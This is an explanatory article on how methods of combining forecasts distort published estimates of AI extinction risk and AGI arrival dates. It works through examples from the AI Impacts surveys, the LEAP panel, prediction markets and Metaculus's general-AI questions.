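# How the Method of Combining Forecasts Distorts Predictions About AI Risk and AI Timelines

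## How many forecasts become one number

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually reach the public as a single figure, such as a year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that does most valuable work at least as well as people do) or a probability that AI will cause human extinction. That figure typically combines the views of dozens or thousands of people who disagree. Some answered a survey, some entered a probability on a forecasting website, and some bet money on future events in a prediction market. The procedure that turns their answers or trades into one number is called an aggregation rule. The choice of rule matters little when people roughly agree, but they disagree about AI risk, and two reasonable rules can turn the same opinions into numbers that differ by a factor of a hundred.

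Suppose five forecasters put the probability that AI causes human extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes one camp that expects AI to take over and probably leave humanity extinct or permanently disempowered, and another, including many economists, that considers such fears hugely exaggerated.

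### What a probability forecast is and how scores reward it

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. One day's weather cannot show that 0.7 was wrong, because both rain and sunshine are compatible with it, but the weather over many days can. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain, and if the same match holds across the whole range of probabilities.

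Comparing forecasters requires a score. A proper scoring rule is a score that forecasters maximize on average by reporting what they believe, but some scores reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is paid the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, reporting these probabilities earns her 0.54 on average (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), while declaring sun certain earns her 0.70.

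The best-known proper rule is the Brier score: the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better. Someone who believes *p* but reports *x* expects a penalty of

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2 = p(1-p)+(x-p)^2,$$

so any departure from the honest answer costs exactly $(x-p)^2$. The other common rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also proper, but it punishes confident mistakes much harder, and a forecaster who gave zero to something that then happened gets minus infinity.

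The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize errors about rare events differently. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 1%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 7.2% has an expected loss about 0.0039 greater than one who says 1%, while a forecaster who says 0.01% has an expected loss only about 0.0001 greater, roughly forty times less. Under the logarithmic score, the two errors add nearly the same expected loss, 0.044 and 0.036. A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score therefore has little reason to think hard about whether a small risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, although much of the AI debate is about that distinction.

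### Why combining forecasts usually helps

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at an English agricultural fair, where some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. According to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), the ox weighed 1,198 pounds and the middle guess was 1,207, while the average individual was much further off. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled.

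The Brier score of the averaged forecast is always better than the average of the individual Brier scores, by an amount equal to the variance of the forecasts. For the five forecasters, that gain is 0.0133 whether or not extinction happens. But this guarantee only covers the average score, so individual forecasters can still do better than the averaged forecast. If extinction does not happen, the averaged forecast of 7.2% scores worse than four of the five individual forecasts.

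How much more a larger crowd helps depends on what its members have in common. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the standard formula. If *k* forecasters have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of those errors correlate at $\rho$, the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right].$$

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. As a result, *k* forecasters with correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred forecasters are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 3.4.

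Real forecasters share errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses 6,608 participants and 497 resolved questions from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events in a tournament run by US intelligence agencies. Three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often as three independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been. Conversation may explain part of this. Teammates who saw each other's forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams, while people who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so other differences between teams could explain some of the teammates' extra shared errors. People who forecast AI risk tend to read the same few arguments and know one another's published numbers, so a survey of thousands of them probably contains far fewer independent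 opinions than respondents.

### The rules

The plainest rule is the linear pool, the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

$$\bar p=\sum_i w_i p_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

Averaging the five forecasts with equal weights gives 7.22%. One person contributes 30 of the 36.11 percentage points in the sum. Differences among the low forecasts barely affect the average, so it makes no visible difference whether the most sceptical forecaster says one in ten thousand or one in a million. This is not always a fault. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out the conditions under which each rule gives exactly the right probability. The linear pool is right when each forecast holds under a different assumption, one assumption is true, and nobody knows which. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which may mean the English or the American city. If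 the five forecasters stand for five rival theories of how AI will develop, each equally likely to be the true one, then 7.22% is the correct answer.

Median pooling publishes the middle forecast, here 1%. The result depends on the order of the forecasts, not on how extreme the others are. Dietrich and List find the median attractive because it is the only value that one majority judges not too high and another majority judges not too low. Absurd answers also have little effect on it. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would have left Galton's median where it was. But it can shift sharply depending on who takes part. If two more people joined the five and both said 5%, the median would jump from 1% to 5%, while the mean would fall slightly, to 6.6%.

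Medians, like means, can also be inconsistent with one another even when each expert's estimates are consistent. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's total equals their output per worker times their number of workers. But the median output per worker times the median number of workers is 2,756 billion euros, while the median total output is 2,900 billion. Questions about AI risk often have this structure, because the chance of extinction depends on the chance that very capable AI arrives and on the chance of disaster if it does. If a report publishes a median for each step, the product of those medians may not equal the median for the whole.

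Then there is the geometric mean of odds, also known as the logarithmic pool. It converts each probability into log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, averages those, and converts the average back:

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\sum_i w_i\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The five log-odds are about −9.21, −6.91, −4.60, −2.94 and −0.85. Their mean is −4.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.74%. On this scale the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 0.1% to 1%, so a forecast very close to zero can lower the average as much as a high forecast raises it.

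Neyman argues for logarithmic pooling with an example in which a monster hides under one of three beds. One person has looked under the first bed and found nothing, and another has done the same with the second. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The linear pool puts only 49.98% on the third bed, while the logarithmic pool puts about 94.6% there, because it gives more weight to very low probabilities. In forecasts of AI risk, a very low probability is useful only if the forecaster has good grounds for it. Someone who writes 0.01% because the idea sounds silly lowers the pooled forecast as much as someone who reaches that number through careful argument, and a single forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled forecast zero.

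The choice between these two means is a choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. Dietrich and List note that averages have a stable meaning only when the scale is not arbitrary. Nothing in the opinions themselves determines which scale to use. The median avoids the problem because the middle person is the same on both scales.

Extremizing is a further step that one can apply to any pooled probability. It multiplies the pool's distance from a reference point, in log-odds, by a factor *d* greater than 1:

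$$\ln\frac{p^{\text{ext}}}{1-p^{\text{ext}}}=\ell_0+d\left(\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}-\ell_0\right),$$

where $\ell_0$ is the log-odds of the reference point. The idea is that forecasters who hold different pieces of evidence should jointly be more confident than any one of them. People often take 50% as the reference, which makes $\ell_0$ zero. With *d* = 1.5 the pool of the five forecasters goes from −4.90 to −7.35 in log-odds, or from 0.74% to 0.064%. The reference point deserves more attention than it usually gets. Neyman's version pushes away from the prior, meaning what people believed before they saw their evidence, and if that prior was 0.1%, the same factor of 1.5 raises the pool from 0.74% to 2.0%. So extremizing can move an estimate of extinction risk in either direction, depending on a number that nobody elicited.

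Reputation weighting gives more weight to forecasters with better past scores. It changes only the $w_i$ in the formulas above. If the forecaster at 30% has a poor record and gets half the weight of each of the others, the linear pool drops from 7.2% to 4.7%. If that forecaster has a good record and gets double weight, the pool rises to 11%. This method uses information that equal weighting ignores, but it is hard to do well in practice. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews five decades of attempts and describes a long-standing puzzle, that simple averages often beat elaborate weights that should in theory be better. Optimal weights depend on how accurate each forecaster is and how their errors correlate, and one has to estimate both from limited data.

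### A market price as a probability

In a prediction market the aggregation happens through trade. A typical contract pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 7 cents looks like a probability of 7%. Whether it is one depends on how people bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start from traders with logarithmic utility, who care about proportional gains and losses and therefore never stake everything on an uncertain event. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q* who faces the price $\pi$ will buy

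$$x=y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

contracts, or sell if the number is negative. Purchases and sales have to balance, and they do so only when $\pi$ equals the mean belief, with each trader weighted by wealth. Such a market is a linear pool in which money sets the weights. If the five forecasters trade with equal wealth, the price is 7.22%. If the one at 30% is four times as rich as each of the others, it is 15.8%, although nobody has changed their mind.

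Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that if traders maximize their expected winnings, each bets their whole budget on whichever side looks cheap, and the price $\pi$ settles at the share of traders who think the event's probability is higher than $\pi$. This price shows only that the mean belief lies between $\pi^2$ and $2\pi-\pi^2$, and is not itself the mean, the median or any other average of beliefs.

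If each of the five forecasters has $1 and is risk-neutral, the market price is 20%. The one believer buys five contracts at 20 cents, the four sceptics buy five opposite contracts at 80 cents, and the market clears. From the price alone, an observer could conclude only that the mean belief lay between 4% and 36%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that for realistic attitudes to risk the gap between price and mean belief is small, typically within a percentage point when beliefs span about ten points. But the gap is widest for prices near 0 and 1, and it grows as beliefs spread out. Their reassurance therefore holds for elections but is rather weak for AI extinction, where the price is near zero and beliefs span several orders of magnitude. Manski's risk-neutral trader is an extreme case, since most people do not bet everything they have. But people who bet small sums for fun may come fairly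 close, because they can afford to lose their whole market budget.

The table below shows the result of each rule for the five forecasters, then with one forecast changed at a time. The reputation-weighted row gives half the weight to the forecaster with the highest forecast, and extremizing moves the result away from 50% by a factor of 1.5.

| Rule | Original five | Highest says 60%, not 30% | Lowest says 0.0001%, not 0.01% |
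|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 7.22% | 13.22% | 7.22% |
| Linear pool, reputation-weighted | 4.69% | 8.02% | 4.69% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.74% | 0.95% | 0.30% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 0.064% | 0.093% | 0.016% |
| Market price, logarithmic utility, equal wealth | 7.22% | 13.22% | 7.22% |
| Market price, risk-neutral, equal budgets | 20% | 20% | 20% |

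Every figure in the table is below 50%, so all seven rows would give "no" as a yes-or-no answer. Tammet and colleagues prove that, with two forecasters, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. The choice of rule starts to matter when somebody acts on a lower threshold, such as a government that would pay for precautions against any risk above 1%.

Tammet and colleagues also simulated how much accuracy is lost by using the wrong rule. When two forecasters held separate evidence about the same event, the linear pool scored 21% lower than the right rule, which adds up their evidence. When each forecast rested on a different assumption, the linear pool was the right rule, and the geometric mean of odds did almost as well. This is some reason to use the geometric mean as a default. However, the forecasters with separate evidence received signals that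 were between 55% and 95% reliable, so most of the simulated probabilities were nowhere near 0.1%, and the small gap between the two rules may not hold for probabilities that low.

### Two yardsticks for distortion

Judging whether a rule distorts a forecast requires something to compare the published number with, such as the outcome. If a platform publishes hundreds of probabilities, anybody can compute each rule's Brier score on the same questions once the outcomes are known and see which rule did better. A single question about extinction could not distinguish the rules this way, but a hundred comparable questions could. If one rule gives 7.2% on every question and another gives 0.74%, the expected number of events is about seven under the first and fewer than one under the second.

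The other candidate is what the participants believe. A market price of 20% misrepresents the five forecasters' beliefs even if nobody ever learns the true risk, because four of them think the risk is 5% or less and the mean of all five is 7.2%. This comparison can be made immediately if somebody has asked the participants directly. However, a number can match a group's beliefs even when the group is badly wrong. A fair comparison also has to state whether it uses the median, which is 1% here, or the mean, because the two differ so much.

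For most questions about AI risk, a combined forecast can be compared only with the forecasters' beliefs, because the outcomes are not yet known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a 2022 tournament that asked 169 people about long-term threats to humanity. By mid-2025 the institute could check their accuracy on 38 near-term questions. Those results help to judge the forecasters, but they don't test the long-range forecasts of extinction. For AGI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts to calibrate against.

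### Why AI questions are hard for every rule

Reputation weighting and prediction markets both work less well for distant events. Reputation weighting lacks relevant track records, because a good score on questions that closed within a year may not transfer to questions about 2050. Markets lose traders. Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that a trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents expects to make 10 cents whether it pays out tomorrow or in five years, and over five years almost any other investment does better. At a price of 20 cents, betting on the event ties up 20 cents and betting against it ties up 80, so sceptics have more reason to stay away and the price drifts up towards 50%.

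The size of the drift remains unclear. Maresca cites a study of more than 500,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade that found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. In his own simulation, which used language models as traders, stretching the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 points. That would matter little for an election, but it would raise the price of an event whose true probability is 1% to about 1.7%.

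Definitions cause a different problem, because pooling forecasts makes sense only if people are answering the same question. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour is 2116, though many readers would take the two phrases to mean nearly the same thing. Even when the definition is fixed, changing the framing can shift the estimates by ten to fifteen years. If half the respondents have one event in mind and half another, the linear pool still has some justification, as in the Cambridge case, but the resulting number is not a forecast of either event.

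When an event is rare, a small absolute error in its probability is a large relative error. Extremizing can also badly distort forecasts of rare events, because their probabilities are far from 50%. Suppose five forecasters nearly agree, giving 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 1.5%. Their mean is 1.0%, their median is 1% and the geometric mean of their odds is 0.94%, so the three basic rules hardly differ. But extremizing by a factor of 1.5 away from 50% cuts the answer to 0.09%, about a tenth of the group's estimate.

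Comparing that second group with the original five also isolates the effect of spread. When the forecasts lie within a factor of three of each other, averaging probabilities gives nearly the same result as averaging log-odds. In the original five, the highest forecast is 3,000 times the lowest, and averaging probabilities gives 7.2% while averaging log-odds gives 0.74%. A better formula can't resolve this difference, because the right answer depends on whether the forecaster at 30% or the one at 0.01% has seen something the others missed.

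## Expert surveys of AI timelines

A forecast of when something will happen is harder to pool than a single probability, because each forecaster has a curve of probabilities across years. The aggregation rule has to combine these curves into one, and the published date is a point on the combined curve. The best-known example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey. It invited researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. The result people usually quote is a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

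### From three answers to one year

No respondent drew a curve. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats that the researchers assigned at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, people gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions used 50 years as the last date. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier wave, and the researchers kept it so that the waves stayed comparable.)

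Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves for positive quantities with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale $\theta$. The probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du,$$

and the fit picks the *k* and $\theta$ that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Take a respondent who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, which were the median answers to the question about all tasks. A curve with *k* = 1.5 and $\theta$ = 16.9 years gives 10.2%, 50.0% and 88.4% at those dates, so this person's beliefs survive nearly intact.

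A gamma curve cannot fit every respondent's three answers exactly, because it has only two adjustable numbers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the worst fits match two points and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result hardly changed. The gamma fit therefore misrepresents a minority of respondents, sometimes badly, but barely affects the published year.

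Next, the researchers averaged the heights of all the curves at each date, with equal weight for the two formats:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac1n\sum_i F_i(t).$$

$\bar F$ is the linear pool, computed separately for each year. The headline forecast is the year in which $\bar F$ reaches 50%, which was 2047 for all tasks. The same curve reached 10% in 2027.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

One can also average curves by fixing a probability and averaging the years in which each person's curve reaches it, instead of fixing a year and averaging the probabilities. The two methods can give very different answers.

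Suppose forecaster A spreads probability evenly over 2027 to 2031, and forecaster B spreads it evenly over 2040 to 2080. By 2029, A is at 50% and B is at zero, so averaging their probabilities gives 25% by 2029. A reaches 25% in 2028 and B in 2050, so averaging those dates gives 25% by 2039, ten years later.

| Chance of arrival | A | B | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
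| 25% | 2028 | 2050 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2060 | any year from 2031 to 2040 | mid-2044 |
| 75% | 2030 | 2070 | 2060 | 2050 |

Averaging dates gives a later date than averaging probabilities for a 25% chance of the milestone, and an earlier date for a 75% chance. Its curve runs only from mid-2033 to mid-2055, so it gives no chance to the years in which A is certain the milestone will arrive, and about 30% to years before 2040 in which neither A nor B thinks it can arrive. Averaging probabilities keeps both opinions and the gap between them. If A and B hold rival theories and one of them is right, averaging probabilities is correct, for the same reason that the linear pool suits the "Cambridge" question. Averaging dates has a better case when everyone is making a noisy estimate of the same quantity, like the crowd that guessed the weight of the ox. Much of the disagreement about AI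 timelines looks like a disagreement between rival theories.

Taking the median avoids the choice between combining probabilities and combining dates, because both give the same result. Add a third forecaster, C, who spreads belief evenly over 2030 to 2050. The median probability for 2040 is C's 50%, and the median 50% date is C's 2040. Adamczewski suspects that this agreement can be proved in general, and the proof is short for an odd number of people with steadily rising curves. The median probability for a year is at least 50% exactly when more than half the group has reached 50% by then, which is also when the median 50% date has arrived. The same holds at any other level. But median pooling gives a narrower range than averaging probabilities. With A, B and C, the median goes from 20% to 80% between 2034 and 2046, while the average probability does so between 2029 and 2056. Both methods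 reach 50% in 2040.

### How far the published year moves

Grace and colleagues averaged probabilities, as in the earlier waves of the survey. Averaging dates would have let a few extreme answers dominate the result. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median respondent put a 50% chance of automating all occupations 70 years away, but the mean answer was about 784,000 years. Some people had answered "never", which the researchers recorded as 100 million years. Three such answers among the roughly 390 people who saw that question would be enough to produce the mean. When probabilities are averaged, those three people contribute zero at every date that matters, whether "never" is recorded as 100 million years or a billion.

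The geometric mean of odds fails too, because many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%. More than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople in the fixed-years format gave a 100% chance that machines could do the job within 50 years. A single 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, and a 0% and a 100% together make it undefined. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme probabilities with milder ones before pooling, and found that the survey's linear pool roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with every answer limited to between 10% and 90%. He considers that a severe restriction, since the survey itself asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

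The median is therefore the practical alternative. Using it instead of the mean barely changes the 50% year as long as all tasks and all occupations stay separate, but it matters for the early years. The raw answers in the fixed-years format show this without any curve fitting. For all tasks within 10 years, the mean probability was 18% and the median 10%. For all occupations within 20 years, the mean was 12% and the median 2%, because most respondents gave very low numbers and a minority gave high ones. For dates around 2080 to 2100, the answers on occupations cluster near zero and near certainty. For still later dates, the median is higher than the mean.

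The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for the date by which there is a 10% or 20% chance of full automation, because under the linear pool a confident minority sets that date. This may be right, since the minority may know something, but the result is not what a typical researcher thinks. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same answer whether one combines the probabilities for a given year or the years for a given probability, but he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low".

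His own headline forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, compared with 2031, 2047 and 2110 in the original analysis of all tasks. Taking the median explains only part of the difference. The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from the decision to merge the question about tasks with the one about occupations.

### Question format and wording

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when machines could do all tasks, which they called high-level machine intelligence, and 774 people when machines could do all occupations, which they called full automation of labour. The forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. These years should nearly coincide, and the researchers do not know why they are 69 years apart. The two questions differed in that only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption,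 and only the one about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked only about feasibility.

The gap appeared in the first wave of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the 50% point 45 years away for all tasks and 122 years away for full automation of labour.

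The question format also affects the forecasts. For all tasks, forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also made a projection from past progress. They asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, and assumed progress would continue at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the answer for tasks and far from the one for occupations.

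| Choice | Date with a 50% chance | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: all tasks or all occupations | 2047 or 2116 | 69 years |
| Format: fixed probabilities or fixed years (tasks) | 17 or 34 years away | 17 years |
| Survey year: 2022 or 2023 (tasks) | 2060 or 2047 | 13 years |
| Pooling: mean or median of probabilities | nearly the same, for each wording | very small |
| Pooling: mean or median of dates (occupations, fixed probabilities) | 784,000 or 70 years away | destroys the forecast |
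| Curve: gamma or exact fit | nearly the same | very small |

The wording of the question moves the headline year far more than the pooling rule does, unless the rule averages dates, which nobody proposes for these data. Readers then choose between the two dates, which the researchers declined to do. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the later date for occupations. He therefore merges the two questions with equal weight, so that nobody can pick the more convenient year. But if the two wordings mean different things to respondents, the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast for either question.

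Who responds to a survey also implicitly determines how much weight each group gets in the combined forecast. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. In the 2023 results, that group expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for this would make the headline forecast only slightly earlier, because the difference in response rates is small.

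Some milestones have now arrived, so forecasts can be checked against outcomes. The pooled 2023 forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the 2024 wave had a median of about 2054 for the same milestone. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. No reasonable pooling method would have produced a forecast of 2026 from a group that mostly expected the 2050s, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, and this error was shared.

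Alexander offers a possible explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). He scored the milestones in the first two waves and found that the 2016 respondents had been too early on six and too late on six. The 2022 respondents were too late on all nine that had happened by mid-2023, including some that AI had reached before they were asked. Over those six years, the typical milestone date had moved three years later. Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds suitable for a hard problem, such as five or ten, and give much the same number whenever someone asks. Averaging thousands of such answers gives a precise estimate of what sounds suitable. The narrow confidence band around the published curve can mislead for the same reason, since it shows how precisely the survey estimates the mean opinion, while individual opinions cover almost the whole chart. In Adamczewski's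 merged results, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so a change in the forecast cannot come merely from a change in who responds. It had 339 experts at its launch in November 2025, and it also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) summarizes most forecasts by the median expert. It attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between people.

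In the linear pool, the variance of the pooled date is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. For A and B, disagreement makes up 78% of the pooled variance, and the pooled standard deviation is 17.5 years. Averaging their dates instead gives a standard deviation of 6.4 years. The median expert's range similarly describes how unsure a typical expert is but leaves out how much the experts disagree, which for LEAP would be about half of the variation.

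The panel's latest forecast for AGI comes from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

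However, the median expert's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on more than half of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The panelists' median probability for that was 80%. If one person held both median views, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80% of 50%, or 40%. It would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts in about 2057. The condition therefore makes the headline date about seven years earlier, roughly half the change that the AI Impacts survey recorded for all tasks between 2022 and 2023. The date is also a forecast of when the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does.

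Asking the panel to predict its own later judgement had already caused an error at the launch. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose that scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for events. Someone who is sure that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid" and the other 77 "moderate" would answer 23%, while giving the rapid scenario no chance of being the panel's top choice. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected both the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

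LEAP also combines forecasts differently for different questions. The eighth wave asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale, and the institute averaged the answers. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to level 8, the "technology of the century", and 24% to level 9. Using means makes sense here because averaged probabilities still add up to 100%, while medians may not. But a few people with extreme views can move the impact forecast, while they can hardly move the AGI date.

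Like the AI Impacts respondents, the panel has mostly underestimated AI progress on questions that have since resolved. Todd, a panelist, expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the eighth wave, experts forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

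In February 2026, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, criticised how the institute had presented the fifth wave. Respondents had forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the post left out a passage from the full report in which many forecasters explained that the benchmark favours AI, because it uses many data-rich questions and compares a stream of new AI systems with a human score fixed in 2024. One respondent noted that with enough attempts some system would eventually beat the human score by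 luck.

The complaint about the word "bullish" is fair, but Good Judgment does not dispute that the median superforecaster answered 2028. It objects that some people gave an early date because they thought the test was easy to beat, and others because they thought AI was improving quickly, and the median does not distinguish between these reasons. The blog post did mention that the significance of the milestone was disputed, though not in this detail. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the view that human forecasters remain hard to replace. Still, a reader who saw only "2028" could easily have taken it as the date when AI becomes the better forecaster, a different question that the panel had not answered.

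## Metaculus's date for general AI

Metaculus is a forecasting website founded by two research scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. Anyone can enter a forecast and revise it until the question closes, which may be years later. Participants state probabilities instead of trading, so the site is not a prediction market. Metaculus scores participants once the outcome is known, and until then it publishes a combined forecast called the Community Prediction. The method for combining forecasts has to set how much a forecast from 2021 should still count in 2026, a problem that a one-off survey avoids because everyone answers at about the same time.

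Two Metaculus questions ask when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one will be publicly announced. Writers on AI timelines often quote the answers. In late 2026, the published date for the second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was 29 April 2030, based on forecasts from about 1,900 people.

### What would count as general AI

Both questions require a single system to pass four tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) lists the tests for weakly general AI. The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. It must score at least 600 on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and do well on the Winograd Challenge, a set of language puzzles. It must also learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge without excessive training.

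The criteria for general AI are harder to meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio, with judges instructed to identify the machine. It must control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. It must also average at least 90% on a large question-and-answer test covering many academic subjects, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. For both questions, the definition that Matuschak quotes in his research notes requires a single integrated system rather than a collection of specialised programs. The system must be able to explain, for example, how it solved an exam problem.

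The published date is therefore a forecast of when one system will have passed all four tests and someone will have announced it. A company could automate most office work without building a system that can assemble a model car, which is one of the tests. One forecaster on the weak question said his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. He moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after DeepMind did roughly that in 2022 with a system called Gato.

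The question on general AI resolves at the first of three events: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. The official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system, even if the question resolves later.

### The published date since 2020

The early history of both dates comes from Astral Codex Ten and The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Two of the 2026 readings come from copies of the question page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and a second Longterm Wiki entry. The others come from Metaculus's own pages.

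| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| February 2021 | 2036 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | | 2031 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
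| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| November or early December 2026 | | 29 April 2030 |

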